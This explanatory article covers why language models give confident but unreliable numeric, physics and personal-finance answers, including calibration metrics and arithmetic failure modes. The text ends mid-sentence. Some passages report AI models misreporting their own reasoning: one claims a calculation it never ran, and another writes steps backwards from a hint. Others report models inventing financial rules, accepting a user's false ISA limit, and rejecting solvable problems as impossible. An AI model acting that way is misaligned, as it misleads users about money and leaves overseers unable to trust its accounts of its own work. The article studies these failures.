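# Why language models give confident but unreliable answers to quantitative and decision questions

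## How a language model produces a number or a recommendation

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People use chatbots for writing, but also to ask what a flat will sell for, how likely a recession is, or whether to open a second shop. The chatbot nearly always replies in complete, confident sentences, but its answers are often less reliable than they sound.

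A quantitative question, such as "How many electric cars will Norway register next year?", has a number, a range or a probability as its answer. A decision-support question is about which course of action to choose, such as "Should I pay off my student loan early or put the money into a pension?" Most decisions rest on quantities, so answering a decision-support question often involves answering a quantitative one. The loan question, for example, depends on an interest rate and on what the pension might earn. We can check a forecast of car registrations against the figure Norway later publishes, but nobody will ever observe how the borrower would have fared by doing the opposite.

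### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In next-token generation, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, a selection step picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible and the selection is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

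The model produces numbers the same way. Suppose somebody asks what a new roof will cost, and after the words "about $" the model's probabilities are 40% for "12", 35% for "15" and 25% for everything else. The reply might read "about $12,000". These figures are illustrative, and a real model may split a number across several tokens, but the reader still sees only one figure, with no sign that another was almost as likely.

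The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its weights) to make the token that came next more probable. This produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. Post-training turns it into one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes several methods. Developers can train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They can also reward outputs that human raters prefer, or outputs that pass an automatic check, which works for mathematics and computer code. The automatic check requires a known right answer, and nobody has one for the question about the second shop when the owner asks it.

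Automatic checks have done much to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the text that the next token depends on, so the model can build on partial results instead of producing the whole answer at once. The same survey gives a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended this line by line. The reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. Written steps can also digress or repeat themselves, and they have helped most clearly in fields where someone can verify each step.

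Models can also use other software through tool calls. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues generating from there. If a model uses a calculator to multiply two long numbers, the calculator does the arithmetic, but the model still chooses which numbers to multiply and can choose the wrong ones.

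Nothing in this process marks a sentence as reliable or unreliable. The sugar cube, for example, came with three tidy justifications. Pre-training favours text that resembles what people write, and a wrong figure fits into a well-written sentence as easily as a right one. Freiberger (2025) similarly argues in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT* that learning the statistics of text teaches a model to sound plausible, which is different from being correct.

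Readers may learn little from an answer's wording about whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers with explanations from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They scored the judgements by how often a right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so most of the useful information in them was missing from the text. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at picking out the errors. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. Experts would presumably catch more errors, but people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

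### Measuring confidence

One response is to ask the model how sure it is. Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that a model expresses, in words or numbers, about its own answer. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right: of all the answers that come with "80% sure", about 80% should be correct. Where stated confidence runs higher than that record justifies, the model is overconfident. (For answers in the form of a range, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value.)

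In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to eleven models. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They also showed the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have long observed in people. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and give the probability that the guess would fall within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers computed the real probability from US life tables. As the margin widened from one year to twenty, average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the real probability rose much more, from 9.6% to 92.0%.

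The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the difference in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average those differences, giving each bin weight according to its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 45 of the first group are right (75%), the gap between confidence and accuracy is 15 percentage points. If 22 of the second group are right (55%), the gap is 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

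A low ECE can mislead, because a model can achieve it without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. For example, two models, A and B, could each get 70 of 100 questions right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% for sixty answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% for the other forty, of which 16 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only B's confidence helps the user decide which answers to double-check.

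The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer or forecast turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.21 and model B scores 0.15.

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability as they see it. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time. Forecasting 0.6 costs (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 when it happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 when it doesn't, so the average cost is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Forecasting 0.9 costs 0.01 and 0.81, and the average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Bluffing loses. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

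q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The left-hand term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no choice of p can remove. The right-hand term is the penalty for misstating that uncertainty, and it is zero only when p = q. Honest forecasts do best under this rule because it squares the error. If it used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an honest 0.6 would have an average loss of 0.48 and a false claim of certainty only 0.40, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

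ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without having been at a particular place on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the fifteen models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, scored 0.367. At the top, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both came in at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The researchers emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That seems a thin claim for the top two, whose scores agree to three decimal places, and a model can also lower its Brier score simply by getting more answers right. The five models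 at the bottom are better evidence that a system can answer reasonably well and still misjudge itself badly.

### What a wrong probability costs

Calibration matters when someone acts on the number. For example, a project that gains 150 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails has an expected result of 150p − 100(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is above zero whenever p is above 0.4, so the project is worth doing if its chance of success is better than 40%.

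The owner asks a model, which gives a 70% chance of success. The expected gain is then 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = 75, so the owner goes ahead. If the true chance is 35%, the expected result is 0.35 × 150 − 0.65 × 100 = −12.5. Over twenty such projects, the owner would expect to gain 1,500 but would lose 250 on average.

An error of this sort does harm only when it moves the probability across the threshold for going ahead. If the true chance had been 45%, the model's estimate would still have been 25 points too high, but going ahead would have been the right decision, with an expected gain of 12.5. The threshold depends on the owner's gains and losses, which the model may never have been given. The owner also cannot learn much from a single project, because one failure is consistent with a 70% chance of success. It takes a series of forecasts and their outcomes to show that "70%" from this source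 means something nearer 35%.

### Where the stated figure comes from

When a model adds "I am 90% sure", it generates the 90% token by token, like the rest of its text. The model generally isn't reading that figure off one of its internal probabilities.

This helps explain an apparent contradiction between experts. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a February 2026 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, complained that "AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately." Yet Freiberger heard the Apple researcher Sinead Williamson tell an audience that language models are on the whole well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which Williamson co-wrote, measured confidence from repeated answers instead of the model's own ratings. The researchers put the same question to a model 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning,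 and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. By that measure, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. The proposed explanation is that training tends to correct miscalibration because doing so is an easy way to improve the model's predictions of the training text. If a model gives 70% of its probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, it would predict the text better by shifting some probability away from them.

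Many models became overconfident after post-training. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions, measuring confidence from the token probabilities. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while ECE rose by 13.1 points. They also asked the models to rate identically worded answers, presented as either the model's own or the user's. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. Tao works with post-trained products and reads their written answers, so both experts can be right.

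It is less clear whether written reasoning improves calibration. In the comparison by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on the life-expectancy questions, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. But Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that calibration got worse when they prompted three open models to reason through a problem and state a confidence together. They also found that the models' internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence were independent, which would explain how a model can have usable information about its chances of being right and still state a confidence that doesn't reflect it. The results may differ because the reasoning models in the first comparison were trained to reason, while those in the second study were only prompted to. But the studies also used different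 models and questions, so it is hard to be sure.

### Three proposed causes

People usually give one of three explanations for why confident answers turn out to be unreliable. The explanations are compatible, but they lead to different predictions.

One possible explanation is that language models generate answers token by token. A calculator follows a procedure that guarantees the result, while a model that answers at once produces whatever figure its training makes probable after that question. If this is the cause, errors should shrink when the model writes out its steps and mostly disappear, at least in arithmetic, when it runs code. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that this explanation confuses levels of description. At some level people are predictors of their next sensation, and nobody concludes from this what people can or can't work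 out. Base models are also well calibrated even though they learn only from next-token prediction, so the explanation might account for wrong sums but not for misplaced confidence.

Another possible cause is missing information about the alternatives that analysts tried. How far to trust a result depends partly on what other reasonable methods would have given. If an analyst tests twenty versions of a calculation and publishes only the most striking one, a model that learns from such texts, or reads one to answer a question, has no information about the other nineteen. The model's own answer likewise gives one figure from one method. If this explanation is right, the problem should be worst where many methods are defensible, and better arithmetic wouldn't fix it. Running the alternatives and showing how far their results disagree should help.

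The remaining explanation is that models face no penalty for being wrong. A consultant who is confidently wrong may lose the client, but a model faces no consequences when the project fails. Many of the tests that developers use also give zero points for both a wrong guess and an admission of ignorance. If this causes overconfidence, penalizing confident mistakes should reduce it.

Wang and colleagues tried such a penalty, training a reasoning model with a reward that subtracts the Brier penalty from the credit for a right answer. ECE fell, but the model got no better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They think this happened because the model rarely produced low confidence figures to begin with, so training had few to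 reward. When they first trained models on examples covering the full range of confidence and then applied the penalty, both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers improved.

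## Exact calculation: answering at once, in written steps or with code

If generating text token by token makes answers unreliable, the errors should show up in exact arithmetic, where each question has one right answer that anyone can check with a calculator. The same model can also attempt the same problem in different ways. Suppose a shop owner has sold 3162 bags at 3163 yen each and asks a chatbot for the total, which is 10,001,406 yen. The model can write the total immediately, work through the multiplication in text first, or write a line of code for a computer to run.

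### Answering at once

A model produces each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A pass takes about the same computation whether the next token is "the" or the first digits of a long product. If the reply opens with the answer, the model has to get those first digits right using only a single pass and whatever it computed while processing the question.

Those are the digits that people work out last. The schoolbook method starts at the right and carries leftwards. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at zero, as a₀, a₁ and so on for one factor and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. The total for column k is

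tₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of tₖ goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For the bags, this gives:

| Column, from the right | Sum of digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 3 | 44 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 4 | 31 | 1 |
| 4 | 37 | 3 | 40 | 0 |
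| 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Columns 4, 5 and 6 come to 40, 10 and 10. If the carry into column 4 had been 2 instead of 3, they would have come to 39, 9 and 9, and the answer would have begun with 999. This happens with 3162 × 3162, which is 9,998,244. Here, changing the last digit of one factor changes the first digit of the answer, so a model that writes from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

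The way models split numbers into tokens complicates calculation further. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Tests in *IGC* (2025) showed that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left, so it would split 3162 into "316" and "2". The token "316" stands for 3,160 here but would stand for 31,600 in 31625, and the model can determine which value applies only from the length of the whole number.

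*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading 2025 models on 10,000 additions each, with numbers of up to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. GPT-5, which splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. But models that split numbers into single digits misaligned the two numbers more often overall, so single-digit tokens aren't an obvious fix.

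Many of the other errors were at "close carries", where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10 and the model carries when it shouldn't or fails to carry when it should. Misaligned numbers and close carries together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's. For some models, the carrying errors looked like independent slips. If the chance of a slip at each close carry is p, the chance of handling n of them without a slip is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit addition has about 15 close carries, so a 2% slip rate would give a 74% chance of a right answer.

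### What happens inside the model

When models answer at once, they may use a different method from the one taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal activity of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model used parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, while another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two gave 95.

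When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but learns to do arithmetic "in its head" without such examples. The tracing method captures only part of a model's computation, even for a short question, so the researchers may have missed something. Still, asking a chatbot how it reached a figure seems a poor way to check it.

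The steps a model writes before its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had run a calculation, but researchers found no evidence of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the steps it computed internally.

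If a model estimates size and exact digits separately, its wrong answers should often look about right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found this in one of the small models they tested. They gave five models 16,991 multiplications, the largest three digits by four, and had them answer immediately. Overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61%, and it generally fell as more columns needed a carry. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it still matched the correct digit in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models showed no such pattern, so different models probably use different methods.

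Near misses are hard for users to notice. If the chatbot told the shop owner 9,998,244 yen, the total would be 0.03% too low, but it would pass the check most people make, which is whether a figure is about the right size.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can fail to learn a reliable method for multiplication even from many examples. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all the numbers backwards, units first, so that the model could work out the carries before producing the leading digits. It still got fewer than 1% of the products right. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, but the model never learned the middle ones, and enlarging it from two layers to twelve didn't help.

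The table for the bags suggests why. Column 3 needs four digit products and a carry that depends on six more, so the model has to combine information from all over the question to get one digit. During training, the model quickly learned the digits at the two ends, then stopped improving.

Either of two changes to the training fixed this. In the first, the examples initially included all the written steps, and the researchers removed a few more at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The resulting model got 100% of the products right without writing any steps. In the second, the model was also trained to predict the column total (tₖ above) as it produced each digit, and it got 99% right. Neither change allowed the model extra steps when it answered, so even a two-layer network can carry out the method, though it didn't learn it from ordinary training on questions and answers.

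*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes neural networks' difficulty with multiplication to writing the digits in one line. In a two-dimensional layout, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring values, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. This corrects the idea that multiplication is inherently too hard for neural networks, although chatbot users do type their numbers in a line.

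Large models have since become much better at multiplying when they answer at once. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models with reasoning switched off on 1,000 products of four-digit numbers. GPT-5.2 got 33.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 98.5%, so a current model would probably answer the question about the bags correctly even if it answered at once. Products of five-digit numbers were still beyond the models tested.

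The limit on what models can do in a single pass is rising, but fairly slowly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a task models can manage without written steps, measured by the time it takes a person. That length has doubled roughly once a year, about half the rate estimated earlier for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

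### Writing out the steps

With written steps, the model can split the bags into four easier products:

- 3163 × 2 = 6,326
- 3163 × 60 = 189,780
- 3163 × 100 = 316,300
- 3163 × 3000 = 9,489,000

The model can then keep a running total: 196,106, then 512,406, then 10,001,406. It can build on each line, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation in one pass, and it has already worked out the carries by the time it writes the final answer. A longer calculation also gets more tokens and therefore more computation.

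Working in written steps helps only if each step is small enough for the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small model that could multiply single digits, keep track of zeros and add two numbers almost perfectly. But its format for long multiplication required it to add as many as nine numbers in one step. It scored zero on multiplication as a whole, answering 43,992 for 983 × 43 instead of 42,269. Adding the numbers two at a time would presumably have helped.

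Models can make mistakes even in short steps. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79. It correctly found 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but added them to get 4858 instead of 4898. Because the model wrote out its steps, a reader can find this mistake by checking one addition rather than redoing the whole multiplication.

The best reasoning models now make few such mistakes. *Sketchpad* (2026) reports results for 100 long additions and 120 long multiplications, with the models set to high reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of the 220 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 216. Both got every multiplication right, and their only errors were in the two hardest groups of additions. The open model gpt-oss-120b got 149 right and failed all 40 additions in those two groups. Long additions give a model many chances to drop or misplace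 a digit, even though they may look easier than long multiplications.

### Running the calculation as code

For the bags, the model could write `print(3162 * 3163)` as a tool call, get back 10001406 and put that number into its reply. It no longer has to work out the carries itself, and the length of the numbers hardly matters.

Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same kind of additions with and without the ability to run code. Without code, its accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and 92.4% of its errors were misalignments or close carries. With code, it usually wrote a short Python script and avoided the large drop that every other system showed. We would expect this result if generating the digits token by token had caused the errors.

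Some errors remained because the model sometimes answered without running code, and sometimes ran the code but copied the result wrongly. The user might not notice either mistake, since the reply can look the same whether or not the model ran code. Software can reduce the risk by always running code for arithmetic and inserting the result automatically. *IGC* proposes building a calculator into the model itself.

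The comparison is clean because both conditions use the same model, but it tests only part of what people need. Bie and colleagues gave the model two numbers and told it to add them. The shop owner might have sold 3162 boxes of twelve bags at 3163 yen a bag, in which case 10,001,406 is too small by a factor of twelve. Or the price might exclude a 10% sales tax that the owner wants in the total. In either case, the code would run correctly but give the wrong total. If the 3162 were a guess, the owner would need a range instead of an exact product. Better arithmetic can't supply missing facts about the person asking, and such gaps are a bigger problem in personal finance.

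### When the calculation is hard but the question is clear

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *TheoPhysEval* that a model can be good at physics even if it needs code to add two long numbers reliably. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Each problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and the researchers turned formulas into numbers so that they could mark the answers automatically.

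They tested five agents, meaning language models with software that lets them use tools. All the agents could write and run code, and each attempted the problems once with web search and once without:

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
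| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the experts who had set the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. There was only one run of each kind, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. There was also no run without code, so the results can't show how much code helped the agents. They do show that a model's weakness at adding long numbers in one go is a poor guide to what it can do with reasoning and tools.

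One problem about black holes resembled a published calculation, but had four dimensions instead of five. A solver had to adapt the equations and then write a program to solve them, which took a co-author of the original paper about a day. Gemini and GLM, with web search, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake that precise calculation could not fix.

On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a related paper, although the question gave different ones. It didn't make this mistake without web search, so the extra information seems to have done harm. GLM made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra rejected two solvable problems as impossible. None of these errors comes from the limits of a single pass, and a faster calculator wouldn't have prevented any of them.

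The only problem that no agent solved was the reverse of the others. Agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution stretched the meaning of some terms in the question. Problems outside a test are more like this one. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in the work, after choosing a theory and deciding which question to answer with it.

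Even for a simple sales total, it is worth asking the model for its formula, inputs and units. If the reply gives "3162 bags × 3163 yen per bag, before tax", a shop owner who sold boxes of twelve can see the mistake without doing any arithmetic.

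## Personal finance: answering without the facts that decide the case

In personal finance, the right answer often depends on facts the user leaves out. "How much can I pay into my pension this year?" has one answer for most British savers and a much lower one for some who have already started taking money out. Even if a chatbot states the rules accurately and calculates correctly, it can give the wrong figure when the user hasn't mentioned a withdrawal that lowers their limit.

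### The Saturn test

*Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by the UK technology company Saturn, tested 18 models on 121 financial questions and found mistakes in 57% of the answers. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The researchers asked each question five times, because answers vary from run to run, and left one retired model out of the averages. The others included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

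| Models and questions | Wrong or incomplete answers |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models, all questions | 57% |
| All 17, easiest questions | 46% |
| All 17, hard questions | 88% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst free model) | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best overall) | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, hard questions | 67% |

The hard questions combined several tax rules with precise figures. But the models still failed 46% of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation, so arithmetic can't be the main problem.

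The strict marking partly explains these low pass rates. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on the markers' list, so an otherwise correct answer failed if it left out one warning. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of including each item, independently of the others. It would pass a question with eight required items 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and one with twenty items 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). These figures happen to match Saturn's pass rates for all questions and for hard ones, though the real lists may have been longer or shorter. A model can therefore have a low pass rate even when its answers are mostly right.

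Randall also gives the shares of several types of failure. Leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline accounted for 18.4% of failures, and other incomplete answers for 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated ones for 2.3%. If each failed answer counts under one type, about 32 of every 100 answers failed because they were incomplete, and about 5 because they relied on an invented or outdated rule. This is less serious than "wrong 57% of the time" sounds, but the invented rules could do real damage. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes an answer in which Claude made up a student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad.

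Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, and according to Chen it has been pressing the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, to regulate financial advice from AI. The reported results don't include scores for human advisers marked against the same lists, so they can't show whether a client would do better with a human. Randall doesn't say whether the models could search the web, which would particularly help with outdated rules.

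Organisations other than Saturn have found problems too. The consultancy Aon ran real pension cases through AI and compared the output with the advice those people had received. Corporate Adviser reports that Aon found some clear explanations, but also wrong calculations, inconsistent recommendations and speculation presented as fact. The consumer organisation Which? scored chatbots' answers to 15 money questions on several criteria. They did fairly well on clarity and context, where Copilot came top with 71%. Which? praised Copilot's checklists and tables, but a clear layout doesn't show whether anything is missing.

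### How a pension answer could cost £17,500

Chen reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority, but doesn't give the question or the model's reasoning. An invented case shows how an error that large can arise.

The annual allowance is the most that can generally go into a person's pensions each tax year with tax relief. International Adviser's *Pensions annual allowance breaches jump 22%* explains that it rose from £40,000 to £60,000 in April 2023. The allowance shrinks for very high earners, and many people who have already taken taxable income flexibly from a pension pot have a £10,000 limit on further payments into one. Anyone who goes over their limit pays income tax on the excess.

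Suppose a 58-year-old who pays tax at 40% took some taxable income from an old pension pot two years ago. The saver now asks a chatbot whether it is all right to pay £53,750 into a pension, and doesn't mention the withdrawal, having no reason to think it matters. The chatbot replies that the limit is £60,000, so there will be no charge. The correct calculation is:

- Limit after the earlier withdrawal: £10,000
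- Excess: £53,750 − £10,000 = £43,750
- Charge: 40% × £43,750 = £17,500

The chatbot's rule is current and its arithmetic is right (53,750 is less than 60,000), but the answer is wrong because the £60,000 limit doesn't apply to this saver. People also make such mistakes without chatbots. In the 2024/25 tax year, 30,440 people reported paying in more than their personal limit, and a financial planner quoted by International Adviser thought the lower limit for high earners had probably surprised some of them.

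Several different faults could spoil an answer to this question, and each needs its own remedy:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated rule | The reply gives the limit as £40,000 | Look up the current rule |
| Missing fact | The saver hasn't mentioned the withdrawal | Ask the saver |
| Silent assumption | The reply applies the £60,000 limit without saying that it assumes no earlier withdrawal | State the assumption |
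| Arithmetic slip | The reply gives 40% of £43,750 as £15,700 | Run the calculation as code |

A web search can find the current limit, and code can do the multiplication, but neither can reveal that the saver took taxable money out of a pension two years ago. The saver knows this but probably doesn't realise that it matters, so the chatbot has to raise it. If the reply had included the words "assuming you haven't already taken taxable money out of a pension", the saver could have spotted the problem at once.

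Users also supply wrong facts. Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the figure and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules. This mistake is harder to excuse than the pension mistake, because the correct limit was public and the models needed to know nothing more about the user.

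### Separating what the user said from what the model assumed

A silent assumption is hard to find in a finished answer, because it can look like something the user said. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) propose a way to separate the two. They break a recommendation into parts:

- facts that the user stated
- inferences that those facts support
- assumptions that the model added
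- firm requirements
- preferences, with their priorities
- the options considered, those that meet the requirements, and the final choice

Hallak and colleagues give the example of a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000. The parent would accept either an SUV or a minivan and would prefer low running costs. If the model lists "SUV only" as a requirement, it turns an open choice into a restriction and excludes every minivan before the comparison begins. If another user mentions harsh winters, the model has good reason to ask about driving in snow, but it can't conclude that the car must have all-wheel drive. Hallak and colleagues list 19 such faults and the evidence needed to identify each one.

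In the pension case, the stated facts are the tax rate and the planned payment. The £60,000 limit on the payment depends on an assumption that there have been no earlier withdrawals. Separating the facts from the assumption makes this dependence easy to see, whereas in the reply the limit looks like a plain fact about the tax system.

The models seemed to handle stated requirements fairly well, as far as the researchers could check. Of 3,129 answers to car requests that specified a transmission type or which wheels the engine should drive, they confirmed that 34 broke the requirement, none of them from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. But they could confirm that only 356 met it. Most of the rest remained unresolved, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car.

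Evidence on added assumptions is more limited. An automatic check for assumptions presented as the user's own views flagged 41 of 100 answers from GPT-5 and none from Claude Opus. The check relied on how the models had labelled their statements, and nobody had validated it against human judgement, so these results don't establish that Claude assumes less.

Listing the user's facts before a model answers may not help much either. For each of 400 car questions, Hallak and colleagues gave Llama-70B, an open model, a list of sentences from the request before it answered. With the list, 22.0% of its choices were cars that online commenters had suggested, compared with 22.9% without it. Commenters' suggestions are a poor measure of good advice, since a different car might suit the user just as well. Such a list also can't supply facts the user forgot to mention.

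### Whether models notice that something is missing

An underspecified question leaves out a fact needed to settle the answer. A model can ask for the fact, give a separate answer for each possibility, or abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise such questions. It combines 20 datasets in which many questions have no definite answer because they are underspecified, rest on a false premise, rely on outdated information or ask about something unknown.

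None of the 20 models tested handled these questions reliably, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made matters worse, reducing abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This is possibly because reasoning training mostly uses problems that have an answer, so a model learns to keep going until it reaches one. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

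A model that notices a fact is missing must also ask for the right one. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this with problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact. The model had to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on simple mathematics problems but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning. They sometimes chose wrongly even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. Financial advice may be harder, since several facts may be missing and the model isn't told how many.

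A study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues at MIT and Stanford suggests that how people phrase their questions matters a good deal. It wouldn't matter much if models reliably asked for the information they needed. The researchers asked 1,000 people to write prompts to an AI financial adviser, describing their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. According to MIT Sloan, they then simulated people's financial lives from age 22 to 90. At each stage, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash prompts from real people in similar situations and had the simulated person follow the model's advice.

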